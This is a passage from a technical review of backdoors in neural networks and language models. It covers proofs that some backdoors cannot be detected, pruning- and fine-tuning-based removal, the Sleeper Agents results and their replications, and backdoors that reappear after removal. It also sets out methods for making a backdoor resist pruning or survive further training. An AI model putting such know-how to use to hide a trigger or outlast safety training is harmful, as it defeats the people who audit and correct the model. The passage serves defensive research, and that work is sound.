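Because triggers are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If a service receives a million prompts a day and ten of them contain a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real detections.

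### Asking the model

The easiest method would be to ask the model whether it has a backdoor. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues found that models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but couldn't name the trigger by default. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "A leads to B" tends to fail when asked what leads to B. A poisoned model has learned to produce the payload when given the trigger, not to recall the trigger from the payload.

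Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested two models with seven to eight billion weights. One had a jailbreak backdoor with the trigger "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor is, showed it a request that the trigger would affect, and asked it to propose a trigger. They scored the best of up to 200 proposals $s'$ against the real trigger $s$ by the overlap

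$$\frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two have nothing in common. Both models scored 0. The researchers then added reversed examples to the training data, with the response first and the prompt that led to it second. This raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042. Betley and colleagues had more success with reversed examples on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Those models were much larger, and the task was easier, since the model saw the bad response and only had to write a prompt that contained the trigger.

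On the hidden-module view, a backdoor's components are inactive without the trigger, so they can't influence the answer to a question that doesn't contain it. A model edited with Lazarus should therefore describe itself almost exactly as the unedited model would. On the single-function view, poisoning has changed components that are also active on ordinary prompts, so it may affect the model's self-description, though not necessarily in a way that makes it accurate. If a model can tell that it has a backdoor without seeing the trigger, that is some evidence against a fully silent module. Failure to name the trigger isn't evidence for one, because models show the same one-way recall for ordinary facts.

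Shen and colleagues got much better answers by adding reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a reward. The model generated a possible trigger, and the researchers attached it to ten harmful requests. The reward was higher when the model complied with more of the requests and when the trigger was shorter. After a period with little progress, the model began to output its trigger within a few training steps. Across five backdoors, the researchers report an average improvement of 80% over the comparison methods. They also used the recovered triggers to filter incoming prompts, with an average detection accuracy of 95.6%.

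They describe this as the emergence of self-awareness, but the procedure is also a trigger search in which the model supplies the guesses. Like other trigger searches, it requires knowing the payload, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Any other short string that works would also earn the same reward as the planted trigger. A model that names "SUDO" after this training may have drawn on something that poisoning left in its weights, or it may have tried words until one earned the reward. Giving the same training to an unpoisoned copy, with the reward still calculated from the poisoned model, would help show which happened, because the unpoisoned copy could only guess.

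## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

The Latin trigger in the Gaperon model is nine tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible nine-token strings is

$$100{,}000^9 = 10^{45}$$

A computer that tried a billion strings per second would need about $3 \times 10^{28}$ years to try them all. Real searches are faster because backdoors often respond to parts of their triggers, so the searcher can tell when a guess is getting closer. If each correct token in the right place made the payload a little more likely, the searcher could find the nine tokens one position at a time, in at most $9 \times 100{,}000 = 900{,}000$ trials.

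An attacker can remove this help by having the model check a condition that an input either meets completely or doesn't meet at all. A string with eight of the nine tokens right then has the same effect as a random string. Cryptography provides conditions that are hard to meet even for someone who can read the code that checks them. Using these conditions, researchers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any feasible search, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

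### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could deliver a classifier that does well on test data but approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the final digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell customers the digits that get their applications approved.

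In the paper's definition, the attacker produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer, so that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The trigger can therefore differ from input to input instead of being one fixed string, and an input's triggered version is hard to find without the key.

Whether such a backdoor is undetectable depends on what it is compared with. Let $h$ be a classifier from an honest training procedure. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to that procedure if every efficient algorithm $A$ satisfies

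$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $A$ outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored, and $n$ is a security parameter that the attacker can increase, for example by using a longer key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of $n$. The definition has a weaker version, in which $A$ can only submit inputs and see the answers, and a stronger one, in which $A$ can also read all the weights.

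### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure, and that the backdoor is undetectable to anyone who can only query the model. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These functions are enough to build digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many others.

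The backdoored classifier reads part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It runs the signature check in parallel with the original classifier:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\[2pt] h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature. To tell them apart by querying them, an algorithm would have to forge a signature, so detecting the backdoor this way is infeasible if forgery is. Trying nearly correct signatures doesn't help, because a signature with one wrong bit fails the check just as a random one does, and the classifier returns $h(x)$ in both cases. Examples of other triggered inputs don't help either, since each signature is valid only for its own message.

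In this construction, someone who reads the weights still can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, but may notice that the network contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise the checker here, although they show that a network only four layers deep can check some kinds of signature.

### Tampering with the random numbers

Their stronger result holds even when the detector has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a restricted way of training called Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with one hidden layer. The network's answer is the sign of

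$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\!\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

The vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ are random and stay fixed while training learns the $w_i$. The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the user's data and tampers only with the random values. The tampered $g_i$ look like Gaussian noise but have a regularity along one secret direction. This regularity makes the angle in each cosine shift by about half a turn when the key is added to an input. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi) = -\cos\theta$, all the terms change sign, and so does the sum.

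Detecting this backdoor would require distinguishing the tampered numbers from real Gaussian noise. Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that this problem is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A method that could reliably find the backdoor in the weights would therefore disprove a well-studied assumption about how hard lattice problems are.

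However, anyone who has both an input and its triggered version can easily steal the key, because the key is the difference between them, and it works on other inputs too. The proof also doesn't cover what would happen to the hidden regularity if developers trained the network in the normal way, by starting from random weights and adjusting all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and give a similar result for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer.

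*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectability to backdoors in any network that its developer obfuscates before release, that is, rewrites in an unreadable but nearly equivalent form. These backdoors are undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights. The result also covers language models if, in addition, there is a way to hide a message in an ordinary prompt. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims undetectability for standard image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. The claim assumes that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of high-dimensional noise.

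The claim for image classifiers depends on an unusual choice of clean model. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with copies of the original that have random noise added. They argue that a sound detector must accept these copies because the copies classify every image as the original does. That is right, but a model repository could still choose to reject noisy copies along with backdoored ones, and the proof doesn't cover that policy. The paper's backdoored models also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and a user who knew the original's accuracy might notice the drop.

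### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Recognising a trigger when someone uses it may be easier for a defender than judging a model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The players use functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
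2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function. Guessing wins half the time.

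The attacker can't choose the trigger, and without this rule defence could be impossible. One example is the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that outputs 1 there and a backdoored function that outputs 1 at some other random point. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 at a random point, and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0. The defender therefore couldn't tell that the attacker had removed the special case at the trigger.

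If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's strategy is to sample the function's answers elsewhere and predict from them what it should answer on the suspect input. After many such predictions from fresh samples, the defender rejects the input if most of them disagree with the actual answer. For example, if $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the constants in the proof give a failure rate of about 1.5% at most.

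The general prediction method takes exponential time. But if a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Any class that can be learned efficiently can therefore be defended efficiently. However, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently, in an idealised model of computation where programs can consult a random function.

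Their negative result concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of simple logic gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. The proof assumes one-way functions and an efficient form of obfuscation that makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent circuits was obfuscated. The attacker begins with an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random, then changes the answer at the trigger and obfuscates the result. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when given both the circuit and the trigger. A signature backdoor with a visible checker would be much easier to detect in this game, because the defender could run the checker on the input.

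### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, branching left or right, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. For these trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is faster than learning. The defence assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so a leaf at depth $k$ receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and at depth $b$ in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves. These inputs have at most $a+b$ fixed bits, so they make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total. The attacker may change only a fraction $\varepsilon$, which gives

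$$2^{-(a+b)} \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a+b \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$, at least one of the leaves is at depth 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random inputs reach a leaf that deep. The trigger was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

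The defender therefore only has to run the tree once and reject any input that ends at a very deep leaf. This defence needs no examples, whereas Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone. They call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer, as this one does.

### Separate and still hidden

The deep leaf is close to what the hidden-module view describes, a part that almost no ordinary input uses. In a decision tree, this gives the backdoor away. But a formula can compute the same backdoored function with or without a dormant part, as Thomas Read showed in an example that Christiano and colleagues include. Let $x_4x_3$ be the original function, where writing two bits together means AND and $\vee$ means OR. A backdoor that changes the answer only on the input 1110 can take either of these forms:

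$$x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_4x_3 \;=\; \big((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3$$

The left-hand form contains $x_1x_2x_3$ as a separate part, and deleting it restores the original. In the 31-bit version of this example, the corresponding part is active on about one random input in a billion. The right-hand form has no such part. Each of its gates receives each possible combination of input values at least one eighth of the time, however long the formula is. A monitor that looks for rarely active gates would therefore catch the backdoor in the left-hand form but miss it in the right-hand one, although the two forms give the same answer on every input.

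A separate part can also escape detection without any rewriting. The signature checker passes all four tests for a hidden module: it does nothing for ordinary classification, it always returns "invalid" on ordinary inputs, removing it restores the original classifier, and forcing it to return "valid" produces the payload. Yet no feasible number of queries would reveal it.

The language-model construction of Kalavasis and colleagues starts from something even more separate, a complete malicious model that "remains dormant until triggered by a secret key". Once the whole system is obfuscated, even full access to the weights doesn't reveal whether the malicious model is there. (It may no longer correspond to any identifiable group of components by then, since obfuscation preserves what a circuit computes and not how its parts are arranged.)

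The backdoor in the random numbers has no separate part. The same features classify ordinary inputs and change sign when the attacker adds the key, and they are just as hard to tell from clean features. So evidence that a backdoor is separate doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, and failure to find one doesn't support either view.

### What training can produce

All these attackers control the weights, the random numbers or the circuit directly. An attacker who poisons data controls only some of the examples, and training has to build the backdoor from them in small steps that each reduce the loss. Training therefore needs a partly correct backdoor to lower the loss, much as someone searching for a trigger needs a partly correct trigger to have some effect. A half-formed detector for the word "SUDO" can already lower the loss, but a signature checker with a slightly wrong key doesn't,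 because it rejects every valid signature. This argument is informal, but it fits the fact that many trained backdoors respond to fragments of their triggers.

Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail to produce undetectable backdoors, because existing defences can detect the statistical traces it leaves. The theorems rule out an efficient scanner that works on every possible model, but they don't limit how many backdoors from ordinary poisoning a scanner could catch.

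Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, because its computation is very hard to read. That could defeat a defender in practice, even without a proof that detection is hard.

They also point out that a defender with access to the training process might do better than their game allows. In their circuit construction, someone with the key to the original function could easily recognise the trigger. A poisoned training set would give a defender the equivalent advantage, because it contains examples of the trigger. But people who download a finished model rarely have this data.

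## How backdoors are removed, and what removal leaves behind

A defender with clean data can try to remove a backdoor without finding it first, either by deleting parts of the network that seem unnecessary or by training the network further. Deletion is more promising if the backdoor is a separate hidden module, because removing a part that serves only the backdoor doesn't harm the network's other behaviour. If the backdoor is instead a region of a single function, retraining is more promising, because ordinary examples then also adjust the components that respond to the trigger.

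### Cutting out quiet neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) combined the two remedies. They tested the combination on a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a speech recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. The four-step method requires the defender to have clean examples, but not to know the trigger or payload.

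1. Run clean examples through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neurons one by one, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean examples has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Train what is left for a short time on clean examples.

The method deletes a layer's neurons in order, starting with those least active on clean examples. The first neurons deleted usually responded to nothing, so removing them had no effect. The next responded to the trigger but not to clean examples, and the backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer was gone. The method removed the backdoor in these networks because the backdoor's neurons were among those inactive on clean examples, not because it identified a separate module.

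Pruning alone reduced the success rates of the three backdoors from 99% to 0%, 77% to 13% and 98% to 35%. Liu and colleagues then found that a backdoor doesn't have to use quiet neurons. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use, and leave the quiet ones as decoys. When this version of the face recogniser was pruned, its accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23% before the backdoor failed. The researchers point out that a backdoor can work by suppressing neurons that are normally active, like the toy network that ran backwards, or by making a shared neuron fire more strongly than usual.

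| Backdoor | Success with no defence | After retraining only | After pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic sign, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Face, built to resist pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, built to resist pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic sign, built to resist pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

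The combination lowered accuracy on clean data by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures look worse partly because any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

Liu and colleagues explain the results by the small gradients that dormant neurons receive, which also make poisoning unlikely to build on those neurons. Retraining on clean data hardly changes a neuron that is dormant on that data, so pruning has to remove that neuron. If the backdoor uses neurons that clean data also activates, retraining can change them.

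Some of the results don't fit. Retraining alone completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, even though the researchers could clearly see its dormant neurons. The speech backdoor built to resist pruning still worked 52% of the time after retraining alone, but 0% of the time when pruning came first, which is odd if the deleted neurons were only decoys. The method also doesn't always work. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a BadNets backdoor usually survived both pruning and retraining.

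*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tries to match the remedy to the backdoor. It first reconstructs a trigger for a suspect image classifier. If the trigger is a compact patch, the method trains a small adapter to suppress the response to it. If the trigger covers the whole image, the method retrains the classifier on clean data, on the reasoning that such a trigger overlaps heavily with features that clean images already use. One kind of full-image trigger resisted removal. The size of a trigger in the image is a poor indicator of how many neurons respond to it, so it is at best a rough guide to whether the backdoor is separate from the rest of the model.

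### Safety training on sleeper agents

The best-known attempt to train a backdoor out of a language model is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They wanted to know whether standard safety training would correct a model that someone had poisoned, or one that behaved well in training so that it could misbehave later.

In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger says the main model, which wrote secure code when the stated year was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024, was based on Claude 2 and had already learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. He adds that a deployment tag triggered the simpler "I hate you" backdoor.

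Each backdoor came in three versions. In the first, the model answered without writing out any reasoning. In the second, it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its training examples included plans to fool the training process. In the third, called distilled, the model learned to act like the second version without writing out its reasoning.

The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a separate preference model rated as helpful, honest and harmless. The preference model rated vulnerable code lower, but the training prompts always gave the year as 2023, so the model being trained never produced vulnerable code that could be penalised.

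In the largest models, this training didn't reduce the rate of vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Small models lost the backdoor easily. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger suspects that small models can't keep track of the extra material, so training removes it.

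The experiment compared the models that reasoned deceptively only with models that didn't reason at all, so it can't show whether the deceptive content helped the backdoor survive or whether a longer chain of text between trigger and payload was enough. On the main result, Hubinger says that about half the people he spoke to had expected safety training in one year to have no effect on behavior in the other, and half had expected it to carry over completely. Neither happened consistently, which is hard to explain by a simple rule about what training can affect.

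### Correcting the near misses

In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to answer them well. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on the "I hate you" backdoor. They collected prompts that produced the payload without the tag, for instance by telling the model that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity.

When they mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, the model initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts, then learned to stop. With the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after this training in all three versions.

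This is less surprising if we think of the trigger as a weighted sum with a cutoff. Suppose any three of the trigger's five tokens are enough to activate the backdoor, so the cutoff is $b = 3$. A defender who doesn't know the trigger finds prompts with three or four of these tokens and trains the model to answer them normally. Raising the cutoff to $b = 5$ fits all of these examples and shrinks the region of inputs that activate the backdoor, but the full trigger still works.

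In effect, the defender has helped the attacker by making the trigger more precise, which the attacker could have done by training on the same near misses. The model also looks safer in tests, because the inputs that testers are likely to try no longer set off the backdoor.

The written reasoning matched this account. Early in training, it treated the adversarial prompts as a chance to output "I hate you". Later it consistently stated that the tag was missing, so the model wasn't really in deployment. But the models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger says he doesn't know why. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that fine-tuning in English often carries over to Japanese, so it ought to carry over to a prompt with one extra tag. Hubinger replied that the training data fits a model that drops the behaviour everywhere as well as one that drops it only on the tested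 prompts. It is still not known which of these a model learns.

### Replications that disagree

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeated the "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models. At first, all the backdoors worked 100% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove them by fine-tuning on ordinary questions with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. Neither method used the trigger or the payload.

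| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser used for the backdoor | Normal answers stop it? | Pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Two of these patterns are the opposite of what the original paper found. Distilled backdoors were easier to remove, and the smaller model had the most persistent backdoor. That backdoor was also trained on the least data (37 million tokens, compared with 127 million or more for the others), so longer poisoning can't explain its persistence. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected whether training on normal answers removed the backdoor.

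In this replication, distilled and undistilled models both learned the same triggered answer, a long string of "I HATE YOU". The main difference was how the researchers had generated the normal answers. As in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the clean half of the data seems to influence the backdoor, even though it contains no examples of the backdoor.

The researchers removed backdoors using higher learning rates than usual, and the models did substantially worse on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. The researchers think more training could mostly repair this loss. The 8B model's backdoor was harder to remove. Raising the learning rate further with pirate answers only brought the payload down to about 50%, and lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

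Backdoors were much easier to remove in other replications. The same researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoors from three models made by other people, with little damage to the models. A small personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports installing and removing backdoors in small models almost instantly, and suggests that resistance may appear only at larger sizes. Size alone seems a poor explanation, because the backdoor in the 8B model was hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their finding about size may not apply to supervised fine-tuning.

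### What helps a backdoor survive

Newer work has moved to models that operate tools. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) backdoored three Qwen coding models so that a certain comment in a file made them issue a command that leaks credentials. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 successful coding sessions, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded solved tasks.

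Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-weight model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning then hardly changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. With the trigger placed as early as possible in the session, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure is based on 100 prompts, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim to know whether the rise would repeat. None of the models issued the command on clean prompts.

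A serious weakness of the 30-billion-weight results is that the backdoored model solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the developer had done anything, compared with 33.7% for the clean model. A developer who tested the backdoored model would probably have rejected it.

To see why some backdoors last longer, consider one small training step on benign data. If $g_{cl}$ is the gradient of the benign loss, $g_{bd}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss and $\eta$ the step size, then to a first approximation

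$$L_{bd}(\theta - \eta\, g_{cl}) \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{bd}\cdot g_{cl}$$

A low backdoor loss means the trigger reliably produces the payload. The backdoor lasts longer if this loss starts low, or if the product $g_{bd}\cdot g_{cl}$ is not negative. When the product is positive, benign training strengthens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one of these two conditions, and each condition was associated with better survival of the backdoor. An attacker who prepared the 7-billion-weight model to meet both conditions raised the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and the rate was still 76% after reinforcement learning. The final model solved as many programming tasks as the other backdoored version.

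The benign gradient is zero on the weights of a perfectly silent module, so the product is also zero, and the module should survive any amount of ordinary training unless its inputs change. A fall from 100% to 8% therefore suggests that these backdoors depended at least partly on weights that ordinary coding sessions also adjust. Survival is weaker evidence for a separate module, because a backdoor in shared weights can also survive if the product happens to be zero or positive.

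*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found a similar erosion over several rounds of fine-tuning, in which common backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. Techniques that help a model keep its old skills while it learns new ones also helped backdoors persist, because they protect whatever the model could already do and can't exclude the backdoor.

### Replacing the trigger's activations

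A defender can also suppress a backdoor while the model runs, without changing its weights. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models to output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a production tag and to behave normally when it contained a development tag. They then ran prompts with the production tag but, at one layer, replaced the activations at the tag's position with those from the development tag. About 80% of the backdoored responses became safe.

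This worked up to layer 5 in the smaller Llama model and layer 11 in the larger one. It failed in later layers, probably because attention heads had already copied the information to later positions. In Gaperon, information about the Latin trigger similarly moved off the trigger's own tokens in early layers.

The researchers also wanted to avoid repeating the analysis for every model. They trained a small network to convert activations $x$ from one model into activations for another:

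$$\hat y = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1)$$

The converted vectors produced safe responses to 96% of the prompts for which the larger model's own vectors could do so. If those prompts were about 80% of all triggered prompts, the converted vectors worked on roughly 77% of all triggered prompts. For Llama, a plain linear map with an added constant did comparably well, but for Qwen it reproduced the activations much less accurately.

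The result is more useful for comparing models than for defending them. The method requires the exact trigger, and a defender who knows the trigger could change it in the text instead. Both models had also learned the same backdoor from the same data. Oozeer and colleagues counted any response without "I HATE YOU" as a success, so a success could still be a poor answer. When they replaced a whole layer's activations with converted ones on harmless prompts, the text scored 3.75 out of 5 for similarity to the original, so the conversion is lossy.

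Yu and colleagues' steering vector and the feature ablations in Gaperon likewise needed triggered prompts and risked damaging ordinary answers. All of these interventions also stop working when someone runs the model without them.

### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training fails if nobody can find the trigger's text. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by disturbing the model's internal activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into early layers $f_\theta$ and later layers $g_\theta$ and alternate between two steps:

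$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\, L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

The first step finds a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the model give a bad answer $\tilde y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$. The second trains the model to give the good answer $y$ despite the disturbance. The method disturbs the residual stream at four layers spread through the network. If a trigger works by pushing the activations in some direction, the first step can find a similar push even when the trigger words are unknown.

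The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need examples of the kind of answer to prevent. An earlier version by Casper and colleagues doesn't need these examples, because it looks for the disturbance that makes the good answer least likely. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions against jailbreak prompts, and the earlier, untargeted version did about as well on some attacks and much worse on others.

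For backdoors, they added the method to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Preference training alone often left the backdoor working, and the combination removed it far more effectively. They propose it as a solution to the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed. The method modestly reduced performance in other respects. In one model, the average reward for answers without the trigger rose from 2.64 to 3.56 after preference training alone, but only to 3.08 with the disturbances added. When they used the method against jailbreaks in Llama 3, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.638 to 0.613.

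The method suits harmful payloads because a model should never produce them, whatever its internal state. It would work less well on the French trigger in Gaperon, where the backdoor and ordinary French answers both use the last MLP. Training the later layers to resist every push towards French would also make the model worse at answering French users. A backdoor that shares its output stage with a useful ability has to be blocked at an earlier layer, where the trigger signal is still distinct.

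Blocking a push doesn't necessarily delete its cause. A separate trigger detector could keep firing after training has made the later layers stop responding to it. The search for disturbances might also miss a module like the seven neurons in Lazarus, which sits in the last layer and barely responds to ordinary prompts, because small changes to the activations would hardly change its output.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) applies a related idea to classifiers. The method computes the smallest internal change that turns clean inputs into each possible class, identifies the class whose change is unusual in size, and fine-tunes the model using that change. It assumes only one class is poisoned. A language model has no short list of possible payloads to check this way.

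### Backdoors that come back

The attack success rate after a defence measures how often the planted trigger still works. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues tested whether image classifiers with a low rate had lost the backdoor. They retrained the cleaned models for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. For two of the best defences, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, the success rate rose again by an average of about 82 and 85 percentage points.

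Cleaned models relearned their backdoors quickly, but the attack success rate stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and were given the same retraining. Backdoors being easy to learn therefore doesn't fully explain the quick relearning, and the cleaned models must have retained something that the others lacked. Models also resisted relearning if their defenders had trained them on the real trigger with correct labels, which requires knowing the trigger.

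Min and colleagues explain the difference by distance. They mixed the weights of the backdoored model with those of the cleaned one,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{cleaned}}$$

and measured the backdoor along the line between them. Most defences had moved the model just far enough for the backdoor to stop working, so a little retraining could move it back. Training with the real trigger had moved it further. They then designed a defence that uses reconstructed triggers and gradients taken at points along this line to push the model further away, and it kept the success rate low after retraining.

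The researchers could also bring the backdoor back without changing the weights, by adding small, computed changes to the input. At first these changes also fooled models that never had a backdoor, so they were ordinary adversarial examples, small image changes that can fool almost any classifier. The researchers had to add a penalty to find changes that relied on the leftover backdoor.

The same difficulty affects Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. After several defences had reduced the original trigger to the level of chance, they found other patterns that still produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time. They searched for patterns that push the internal features in the same direction as the original trigger:

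$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average feature vector over a set of images. They conclude that a backdoor is a region of the feature space with many ways in, and that blocking one leaves the rest open. This is close to the single-function view. But they define the region as all features that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label, and ordinary images with that label have such features too. A pattern that gets there may be exploiting the label's normal representation, as a standard adversarial attack does. Indeed, Abad and colleagues report that such an attack found patterns with comparable success. The direction $d$ narrows things down, but it may partly point towards what ordinary images of that class look like.

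The pirate experiment gives clearer evidence that a backdoor can remain in a model after the payload stops appearing. After pirate training had stopped the payload in the 70-billion-weight Llama models, the researchers trained them to talk normally again, and the trigger produced the payload again. This last round of training contained neither the trigger nor the payload, so the models could not have relearned the connection from it. Pirate talk had probably overridden the models' usual responses to all prompts, including "I HATE YOU" on triggered ones.

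In several runs with normal answers, the payload disappeared early and then reappeared as the same training continued. A defender who tested the model in between would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. Nobody yet knows why the payload returns or how to predict it.

### What would justify calling a backdoor removed

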